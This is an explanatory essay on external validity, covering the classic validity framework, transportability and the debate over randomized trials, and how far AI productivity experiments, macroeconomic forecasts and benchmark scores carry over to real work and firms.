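# External validity: do AI experiments and evaluations generalize to the real world?

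## What is external validity, and when can a result be carried to another setting?

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one study holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Suppose a company randomly selects half of its newest customer-support agents to receive an AI writing assistant, and after two months this half resolves more complaints per hour than the rest. Because the selection was random, the assistant probably caused the difference. A hospital manager who reads the study still does not know whether the assistant would help experienced nurses write discharge notes. The nurses are different people doing different work, they may get a later version of the software, and the hospital would need a different measure of success than complaints resolved per hour.

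Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from education research of the early 1960s. It has since spread to economics, medicine and regulation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, has its own definition of external validity for evaluations of AI models.

### Campbell and Stanley's distinction

Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalizes to. They called internal validity the basic minimum, because an experiment can't be interpreted without it, and warned that features of an experiment that strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other.

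A randomized trial assigns the treatment by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. This is the standard way to achieve internal validity. It helps much less with external validity, because assigning volunteers to groups by chance doesn't make them more like people outside the trial.

Threats to internal validity, such as practice, fatigue or a news event, can change people's scores even without the treatment, and a control group exposes this because its scores change too. A threat to external validity is an interaction, in which the treatment works only, or works better, in combination with some other feature of the study. Both groups share that feature, so comparing them doesn't reveal the interaction. Campbell and Stanley listed four such threats.

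One threat to external validity is the interaction of testing with treatment, where taking a test beforehand changes how people respond to the treatment. Their example was an audience that fills in a 100-item questionnaire on anti-Semitism and then watches a film against prejudice. Some ordinary viewers might enjoy the love story and miss the message, but people who had just answered the questionnaire would be unlikely to miss it. The few experiments done by then had found that a prior test either made no difference or weakened the treatment's effect. With AI, office workers who have just taken a quiz on chatbot errors may trust a chatbot less than colleagues who haven't.

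The threat that matters most for what follows is the interaction of selection with treatment. Campbell and Stanley imagined a researcher who is turned down by nine school systems before a tenth accepts. The tenth almost certainly has higher morale and less fear of inspection than the others. The difference limits how far the result generalizes if it makes the new teaching method work better there than elsewhere, but not if it merely raises pupils' scores equally in both groups. Similarly, a firm that volunteers for a trial of a coding assistant may have unusually orderly code, on which the assistant does unusually well.

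Reactive arrangements are features of an experiment that let people know they are in one and start them guessing what the experimenter wants. Programmers who know that a researcher is recording their screens may check an assistant's suggestions more carefully than they normally would. Campbell and Stanley admired a 1958 study that avoided this problem. Teachers in 12 school systems rolled a die to decide which students got written comments on their tests, and measured the effect with the next scheduled test. The comments helped, and as far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 students knew of the experiment.

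Multiple-treatment interference occurs when the same people receive several treatments and the effects of the earlier ones persist. Someone who tries three AI models in an afternoon prompts the third with habits learned on the first two.

Campbell and Stanley thought that better design could not settle external validity. Statistics can deal with internal validity, within the limits of probability, but generalizing always means extrapolating beyond the sample, so the researcher has to guess which features of a situation matter. For example, researchers ignore a classroom's orientation in the earth's magnetic field, but someone experimenting on iron bars should consider it. These guesses rest on an assumption that Campbell and Stanley called the "stickiness" of nature: the closer two events are in time, space and measured value, the more they tend to follow the same laws. They therefore advised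 making an experiment as similar to the conditions of application as internal validity allows. They did not treat artificiality as a fault in itself, since physics and chemistry had advanced with little concern for representativeness.

### Later definitions, and an objection

In 1979 Campbell and the psychologist Thomas Cook expanded the two types, internal and external validity, to four by adding statistical conclusion validity and construct validity. Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support the claim that treatment and outcome vary together. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. Lines of code per day, for example, may capture typing better than productivity. People often confuse external validity with ecological validity, which is how closely a study's tasks and conditions resemble those of ordinary life or work. A trial with professional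 programmers on their own projects has high ecological validity, but its result may still hold only at their firm.

In 1982, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to putting internal validity first. According to Creative Wisdom's *Threats to validity of Research Design*, he argued that a causal effect that holds only under the conditions of the study is useless to a decision-maker, so the inference must extend to the setting where someone will act on it. Campbell moved in the opposite direction in 1986, when he renamed internal validity "local molar causal validity". "Local" limits the claim to the people, place and time of the study, and "molar" means that the claim covers the treatment as a whole, regardless of which part produced the effect.

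External validity concerns whether a causal relationship holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. This definition, now in general use, comes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002). The book also treats construct validity as a kind of generalization, from the particulars of a study to the concepts they represent.

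One objection is that the line between internal and external validity is confused. Suppose the support agents who got the AI assistant also got an enthusiastic trainer. If the researcher concludes that the assistant raised productivity, the trainer is a rival cause and the study lacks internal validity. If the researcher concludes that the assistant and trainer together raised productivity, the study is internally valid, and the problem arises only when another firm buys the assistant without the trainer. The same flaw is therefore internal or external depending on how the researcher words the finding. Campbell's relabeling seems to fix this by restricting internal validity to the effect of the whole package and leaving the question of which part produced the effect to construct validity. But few readers want only that narrower internal claim, which was roughly Cronbach's complaint.

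### Reweighting a result for a new population

Sometimes a researcher can calculate what a result implies elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied what they call transportability: the conditions under which an effect measured in one population can be computed for another where no experiment is possible. Their method starts from a diagram of the causes at work, which marks where the two populations may differ. In the simplest case they differ only in their mix of some characteristic *z*, such as experience. The formula is then:

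P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here P refers to the study population and P\* to the target setting, the population and circumstances to which someone wants to apply the result. The expression do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as an experimenter does, instead of observing people who chose it themselves. The formula multiplies the result for each group in the study by that group's share of the target population, then adds up the products.

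Suppose an AI tool raises novices' output by 30% and experts' output by 0%. If half of the workers in a study are novices, the average gain is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%. At another company, where one in five workers is a novice, the expected gain is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0% = 6%. A manager there who assumed the study's 15% would be predicting 2.5 times the expected gain.

The 6% is an average of individual workers' gains, so it can differ from the gain in the company's total output. If a novice produces one unit and each expert produces two, one novice and four experts produce nine units together. The tool adds 0.3 of a unit, which raises total output by only 3.3%.

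The calculation depends on the assumption that the effect within each group is the same in both settings. This assumption fails if novices at the second company do harder tasks, use a weaker version of the tool, or have no one nearby to catch its mistakes. It also fails when the characteristic that matters was not recorded. Personnel files show workers' experience, but the tool's usefulness might depend on the quality of the firm's documentation, which is harder to look up. If a group such as interns was absent from the study, the formula cannot be used for that group, because there is no measured effect to reweight.

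### The dispute over randomized trials

Economists have argued somewhat heatedly about these assumptions, because randomized trials became a favored way to judge anti-poverty programs. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright made the skeptical case in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They argue that a trial estimates an average effect for the people in it, who are often just a convenient sample, and that applying the result more widely requires a justification from outside the trial.

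They call the other conditions a treatment needs in order to work its support factors. For example, a television left on can burn down a house only if there is also something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. If *w* stands for a person's support factors, the effect of the treatment on that person is a function θ(w), and the trial measures the average of θ(w) over its participants. Another population will have the same average effect only if its average of θ(w) is the same, and support factors tend to vary from place to place.

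Conditional cash transfers, which pay parents whose children attend school or visit a clinic, are a favorable case for carrying results to other settings. They depend on parents wanting the money and not much minding schooling, and on a working school being within reach. Many countries meet those conditions, which helps explain why the transfers have worked in many of them. But Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance from the AidGrade database, and these range from −8 to +38 percentage points.

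Repeating a result does not by itself show that it will hold in new circumstances. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that infers from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, until Christmas morning, when he wrings its neck. A randomized trial would have led to the same inference. Deaton and Cartwright were criticizing the practice of ranking programs by results from different countries. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network that runs randomized trials, had published a table of extra years of schooling per $100 spent, with 11.91 for deworming in Kenya and 0.23 for a program in the Dominican Republic that dealt with the perceived returns to education. The table shows donors which program added the most schooling per dollar where it was tried, but not whether deworming would beat the other program in the Dominican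 Republic.

The economist Guido Imbens is the best-known defender of randomized trials in this exchange. Bauchet (2009), in *Econometric debate on randomized controlled trials (RCTs)*, summarized an earlier round in which Deaton held that economists had overhyped experiments, and Imbens answered that the alternatives rely on assumptions that are often not quite convincing. Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, a reply to Deaton and Cartwright, credits newer methods, including randomized experiments, with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s, and worries that the critique could push researchers back. The statistician Stephen Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, found some of Deaton and Cartwright's criticisms of randomization invalid but liked the part on generalizing results much more.

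Thomas Cook, who helped define the validity types, distinguishes an absolute and a relative case for randomized experiments (Cook, 2018). The absolute case is that using them guarantees a valid causal inference. The relative case is that they do better than the available alternatives. Deaton and Cartwright seriously weaken the absolute case, while Imbens mostly defends the relative one. Whether randomized trials keep their advantage when a result is applied in another setting is an empirical question, and an energy-saving program in the United States provided data to test it.

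### What happened when programs expanded

Opower, a company that sold an energy-saving program to utilities, mailed households letters that compared their energy use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. Nearly every utility that bought the program ran it as a randomized trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households. The trials are an unusually clean test of external validity because the letters were much the same everywhere, recipients generally did not know they were being studied, and only about 0.6% opted out in the first year. Reactions to being studied and differences in treatment can therefore explain little of why results at some sites failed to predict results at others.

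Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the electricity savings at the next 101. Savings averaged about 1.7% at the early sites but only 1.26% at the later ones. Reweighting the early households to match the later ones on traits such as electric heating and house size gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high. A regression adjustment for the same traits gave a prediction 0.66 points too high, which is worse than making no adjustment. In a nationwide program, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

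The problem was that the early sites differed from the later ones in ways that household data did not capture. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more eager to join, and their customers also responded more strongly to the letters. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and extended the program to others later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for early results before joining, and the program worked less well for them.

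A prediction based on many sites can hold even when the sites differ, as long as the studied sites are as good as randomly drawn, because the differences then average out. Allcott's sites were not randomly drawn, and ten replications shared the same bias. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would support an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

Allcott also estimated the savings without the control groups, using changes in electricity use over time. For a given site, these estimates were less accurate than trial results from other sites, so the findings don't favor giving up on randomized trials. The evidence comes from one program with a metered outcome, but it supports both Imbens's case for randomized trials over the alternatives and Deaton and Cartwright's caution about extrapolating from them.

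Site selection cannot explain a second failure, because the researchers randomly assigned the setting. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied 192 government primary schools. Earlier trials had found that extra teachers on short-term contracts, who could lose their jobs if they performed badly, raised test scores at low cost. The researchers assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to get one through the Kenyan government, and 64 to get none. Both programs used the same contract terms.

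Under the charity, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread). Under the government, they rose by about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. But final scores alone give effects of 0.15 and 0.12, with no clear difference between them. The gap appears only after adjusting for scores before the program, which happened to differ between the groups. That adjustment is reasonable, and a second method of making it gave much the same gap, but the result is a little less certain than Allcott's.

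If the gap is real, reweighting could not have predicted it. Random assignment gave both programs the same kinds of schools on average, so reweighting predicts the same effect for both, but the effect within each group changed with the employer. Bold and colleagues offer some tentative reasons. Teachers in the government program waited longer for their salaries, and longer delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores. Four months into the trial, the government also hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union fought for them to get permanent jobs and union wages. Contract teachers in the government program may then have stopped believing that their jobs depended on how well they taught. A small trial run by the charity alone would have given the union little reason to fight, and its results would have looked good.

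## Do productivity experiments predict what AI does to firms and economies?

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth generalize much further than the Kenyan researchers, who applied a result from one employer to another in the same country. One prominent forecast bases its estimate of how much AI saves on two early studies, one of professionals doing short writing tasks online and one of support agents at a single company, and applies that estimate to the whole US economy.

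### The writing trial and the support desk

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomized trial with 453 college-educated professionals, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the two tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%)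 less. Graders from the same occupations, who didn't know which group a text came from, scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

Most participants found the tasks realistic. But a third of the group given ChatGPT handed in its first answer unedited. The rest spent about three minutes editing on average, and their texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The trial therefore measured mostly what the chatbot could do alone, on tasks that required no knowledge of a particular company and little factual precision. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller effects in the real economy.

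The second study has much higher ecological validity. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. The AI tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. It was built on GPT-3, an older model, and trained further on the company's chats, with extra weight given to those of the best agents. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

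The tool was introduced in stages rather than through a randomized trial. Managers decided who got it and when, mostly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. Agents who eventually got the tool were resolving 2.0 problems per hour before they had it, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared each agent's change after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. This gives the right answer if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. A check based on when each team first got access, which depends less on managers' choice of individuals, found a larger gain. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, and its results were similar, but the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare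 the treated agents with everyone else.

So the causal claim is reasonably secure, though less so than in the writing trial. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against generalizing from one tool, one firm and one occupation. They point out that the company's product and its customers' questions changed little, and that old chats might be a worse guide in a business that changes quickly.

A productivity gain on one task is also a smaller gain on the whole job. If a manager spends an eighth of the day on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, cutting that time by 40% frees 5% of the day. Support agents are unusual because chats make up most of their work, so a gain on chats raises their overall productivity by nearly as much.

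### From two studies to 0.66%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turned such results into a forecast for the US economy with a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labor and capital, by the saving times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For many activities, the gains add up:

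ΔTFP ≈ Σ_i (share of GDP)_i × (cost saving)_i

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that about 20% of US work consists of tasks that AI could take over or speed up. Economists call these tasks "exposed". Automating an exposed task isn't always worth the money, so he assumes that firms will find it profitable for 23% of them within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of work affected

For the saving, he averages the 40% from the writing trial and the 14% that an early draft of the support-desk study reported, which gives 27%. But this is a saving on labor, and labor makes up only a little over half of the cost of the work. The saving on total cost is therefore about half as large, and the last step is to multiply it by the share of work affected:

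0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 14% saved on total cost

0.046 × 0.14 ≈ 0.66% higher TFP after ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu treats it as an upper limit because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and an AI system has no objective measure of success to learn from. A support chat either solves the problem or doesn't, but nobody may ever find out whether a company promoted the best person. Allowing for such tasks lowers the total forecast to 0.53%. It would fall by about that much if, for instance, a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and brought a quarter of the usual saving.

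The 23% is the least secure input. It comes from computer vision research that compared the cost of building systems for visual tasks with the wages they would save. Applying it to other kinds of AI is an extrapolation. A vision system may need expensive training for one firm's particular products, while a firm can rent a language model that already handles thousands of tasks. If all of the exposed work became profitable to automate, the same formula would give about 2.9% instead of 0.66%.

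### Why other forecasts are larger

The two studies tested models from 2020 and 2022, and the forecast holds their savings fixed for a decade. Newer models do far longer tasks. The writing trial's tasks took half an hour, whereas in January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, extrapolated from users' conversations that Claude would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 19 hours. That figure is inflated because users pick tasks they expect to work. Better models could raise the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving together. The formula multiplies the three, so doubling each would raise the result eightfold.

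Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online forum post, contrasts the forecast with the immense effects that many others expect, including other academic economists. The best argument for a much larger effect is probably that AI could speed up research. Research and development make up about 3% of US GDP. If AI halved their cost, the gain under Hulten's theorem would be a one-time 1.5%. That leaves out the resulting inventions, which could raise productivity in every industry for years. AI may also create new kinds of work. Acemoglu replies that some of it could have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. That is a fair point about welfare, but it doesn't limit how much valuable new work AI might create.

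Even without these extra channels, forecasts differ greatly. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It counted about 40% of GDP as substantially exposed to AI, and that assumption alone would double Acemoglu's result.

Anthropic arrived at a much higher number in November 2025. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic then applied Hulten's theorem, assuming that the whole economy would adopt current AI within ten years for every task in the sample. It calculated that this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, and about 1.1 points to TFP growth.

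Over a decade, this is about 16 times Acemoglu's figure. The inputs below show roughly where the difference comes from. Anthropic did not publish the share of work affected in this form, but it can be derived from the company's other numbers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% |
| Saving on that work | 27% | about 80%, entered as a logarithm (1.6) |
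| Labor's share | about 0.53 | about 0.6 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% |

The difference in the share of work accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the difference in time saved accounts for a factor of six. Anthropic measures the gain as the logarithm of the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, so a task that takes a fifth as long counts as ln 5 ≈ 1.6, twice the 0.8 that a plain 80% saving would contribute. This choice roughly doubles the time-saving factor, from three to six. It hardly matters for savings as small as 27%.

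The 80% is also weaker evidence than the savings in the two studies. It has no control group and leaves out the time people spend checking and finishing the work after the conversation. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, a respectable result given that Claude saw only a title and a description. But this shows how well Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, and is little evidence of how much time AI saves. Randomized trials have mostly found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in one, by the evaluator METR, AI slowed experienced developers down.

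Anthropic's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In January 2026, Anthropic reduced each saving according to how often Claude succeeded at the task, and the estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for its chat product and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. It then allowed for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, so the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. With a moderately strong limit, the estimates fell to 0.8 and 0.6. If workers could shift their time toward the tasks where AI helps most, the gain before adjusting for failures would rise from 1.8 to between 2.2 and 2.6.

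A footnote shows that the estimate is even more sensitive to which tasks are counted. The 1.8 figure includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic chose the threshold of 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

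### What happened when workers and firms adopted AI

If AI's effect on the economy turns out small, the experiments may still have generalized, because slow adoption, bottlenecks or mismeasurement could also explain it. If the experiments did fail to generalize, people who use AI at work would save little time even on the tasks where they use it. If adoption is slow, users would benefit, but there would be few of them, or they would use AI for little of their work. If there is a bottleneck, people would finish particular steps faster without completing the final product any sooner. If the effect is mismeasured, firms would be producing more value than official statistics record.

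The support-desk result has held up fairly well in a similar job elsewhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. It didn't reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Results were much the same at the company in the original study, where chats got faster, the share of problems solved rose only slightly (a statistically insignificant change), and top agents' work got slightly worse. The gain in speed therefore carried over to another firm and country, but it is less clear whether the 15% gain in problems solved per hour did, because a customer who returns may not have had the problem solved.

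Across whole jobs the savings look smaller. In a study of eleven Danish occupations by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, users of AI chatbots reported in 2024 that they saved about 2.8% of their working hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). This is compatible with the writing trial, since a 40% saving on 7% of someone's work comes to 2.8%. Even this saving would raise TFP by about 0.66%, the gain Acemoglu allows for a whole decade, if workers who earn 45% of all wages achieved it and turned all of it into output. But people's reports of time saved are unreliable, and they may spend the saved time on longer breaks or on polishing work that was already good enough.

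There is good evidence of delay. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation and reported which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no task had a rate above 70%. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did them used AI, so Anthropic's assumption of universal adoption was still far from true.

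The survey is also relevant to the first step of Acemoglu's calculation. Scores that predict which work AI could affect explained 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption among occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of privacy rules and rigid procedures, while some workers with more freedom in their jobs used it more. An exposed share of 20% may therefore be about the right size but include the wrong tasks, which matters if AI saves more on some tasks than on others.

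Much of the variation in AI use is between people who do the same work. The task alone accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding a separate adjustment for each worker raised this to 44%, while age, education, race and sex added almost nothing. Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Bick and colleagues suggest that people learn on one task and then try others, though they note that early adopters may have been keener to begin with. If they're right about learning, adoption will keep growing even without better models.

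Their results also weaken forecasts based on chat logs. The logs contain no information about people who don't use AI, and the software that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no data on the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer's request to edit a contract, for example, should be classified as drafting legal documents. Anthropic's estimate weights tasks by wages and working time rather than by number of chats, so this error doesn't carry over directly, but it can change which tasks pass the threshold to be counted.

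A study that measures only one step of the work can easily miss bottlenecks. If AI doubles the amount of code programmers write, someone still has to review and test the extra code and decide whether anyone needs it. A researcher who measured only the amount of code would report a real effect but could badly overestimate the increase in software that reached users.

National statistics are harder to interpret. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, calculates that US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. AI probably didn't start the acceleration, which began while investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at an unusual rate, but it may have contributed since. Productivity growth picked up somewhat more in industries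 that use more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance, largely because retail productivity rose sharply with little AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, though Syverson acknowledges that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically risky.

Even a small contribution from AI would be evidence against the lowest forecast, Acemoglu's. His upper limit averages roughly 0.1 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year, and AI would already exceed that if it caused a fifth of the 0.7-point acceleration. The data can't yet show whether AI contributed that much. Part of any contribution could also come from firms' spending on data centers and equipment, which can raise output per hour without raising TFP.

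Mismeasurement could hide a larger effect. When a company pays employees to reorganize its work around AI, accountants record the wages as a cost, but they don't record the improved way of working as an investment. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first. Later the company benefits from the reorganization, and because nobody counted it as an input, measured productivity growth is too high. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Syverson, who helped develop the idea, says the first phase could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

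The J-curve is plausible, since factories also took decades to reorganize around electric motors. But it makes large forecasts hard to refute, because a decade of weak growth would fit either a large hidden gain or no gain. Distinguishing the two requires firm-level evidence, such as whether companies that spent heavily on retraining and reorganization later produce more than similar companies that only bought the software.

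## Do benchmark scores show what AI can do in real work?

Productivity experiments take months, and by the time researchers publish them, newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are much faster, and a company can run a new model through one before releasing it. People who expect AI to do far more than the early experiments found therefore often cite benchmark scores.

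It takes two inferences to get from a benchmark score to a claim about real work. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in a programming benchmark. The first inference is that the model is good at programming, which assumes that the benchmark captures programming ability (construct validity). The second is that a company will finish its software sooner by using the model, which also assumes that the ability carries over to the company's own code, staff and procedures (external validity). The first inference fails if the model has memorized the answers. Even if the model programs well, the second may fail, for example if the company's programmers spend most of their time deciding what to build.

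### From a score to an ability

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed them down with a keyword search and an AI model that discarded irrelevant papers. Then 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its creators concluded.

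About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, even though a lead of 75 to 70 on a 100-question test could easily be luck. About 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. A company would most need a comparison between the benchmark and a more realistic setting, which 31% of the papers made.

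The AIME, a mathematics exam that AI developers often use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about using it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

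The review's expert coders agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. The sample also leaves out anything published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely cited ones.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and contamination

Even a well-designed benchmark can give a misleading score. One cause is test-set overfitting, in which developers repeatedly keep the methods that score well on a test until their models suit its quirks. This can happen even if no one trains a model on the test questions. To detect it, researchers collect new questions in the same way as the old ones and check whether the models that benefited most from this tuning lose the most points on the new ones.

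Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a test and those a system handles in use. A model that answers tidy exam questions may do worse on rambling ones from customers. Even when the test is sound and the score is accurate, the score can apply to different cases from those in use. Researchers look for this shift by scoring models on samples from actual use, or by checking whether models make more errors on the kinds of cases that are more common in use than in the test, such as long questions.

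A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. If a model can recite the rest of a question from its first few words, the question was probably in that data. Another sign of contamination is a lower score on new questions of similar difficulty. Models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

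A drop in scores on new questions could come from any of these causes, so researchers have to look at which models' scores drop and on which questions. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers had used to compare vision models for most of a decade. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested existing models, whose accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

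A small distribution shift is a likelier cause of the drop than overfitting, because the new photographs were a little harder. When the team selected photographs whose labels people agreed on more often, most of the drop disappeared. Overfitting from years of competition on the old test should have hurt the newest models most and reduced their lead over older ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. The old scores therefore overestimated accuracy on new photographs, but they were a good guide to which model was better.

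Contamination is a bigger problem for language models, because developers train them on much of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark, which it had helped create, had lost its value. Some of the problems had been in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

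Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two flaws can also interact. If a test requires a detail that the problem description leaves out, such as the exact name of a new function, a model that has memorized the original solution has an advantage over one that works out its own. Near the top of the scale, a model's lead may therefore reflect memorization more than skill.

### Medical chatbots and their users

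A model can have the ability a benchmark measures and still be of little use to the people who consult it. Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, also led a randomized study, published in 2026, of the public using chatbots for medical advice. The 1,298 British participants read scenarios written by doctors and had to say what the patient might have and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

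Working alone from the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

Most of the drop in performance happened in the conversation between participants and the model. Participants often left out symptoms that mattered, and sometimes didn't act on a correct suggestion. The model's performance on medical exam questions, or with patients simulated by another AI model, did not predict how badly real users would do. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a benchmark that supplies every symptom at the start can't measure that.

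### The METR developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI with expert programmers. METR recruited 16 who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

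The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, the trial measured how long each task took rather than how much code they wrote. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

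The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it lengthened them by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even afterwards, they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

This result is strange because the developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it. AI could slow them down only if they misjudged when it would help or, as some reported, accepted a slower method because it took less effort. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects so well that it had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial was too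 small to establish how much each factor mattered.

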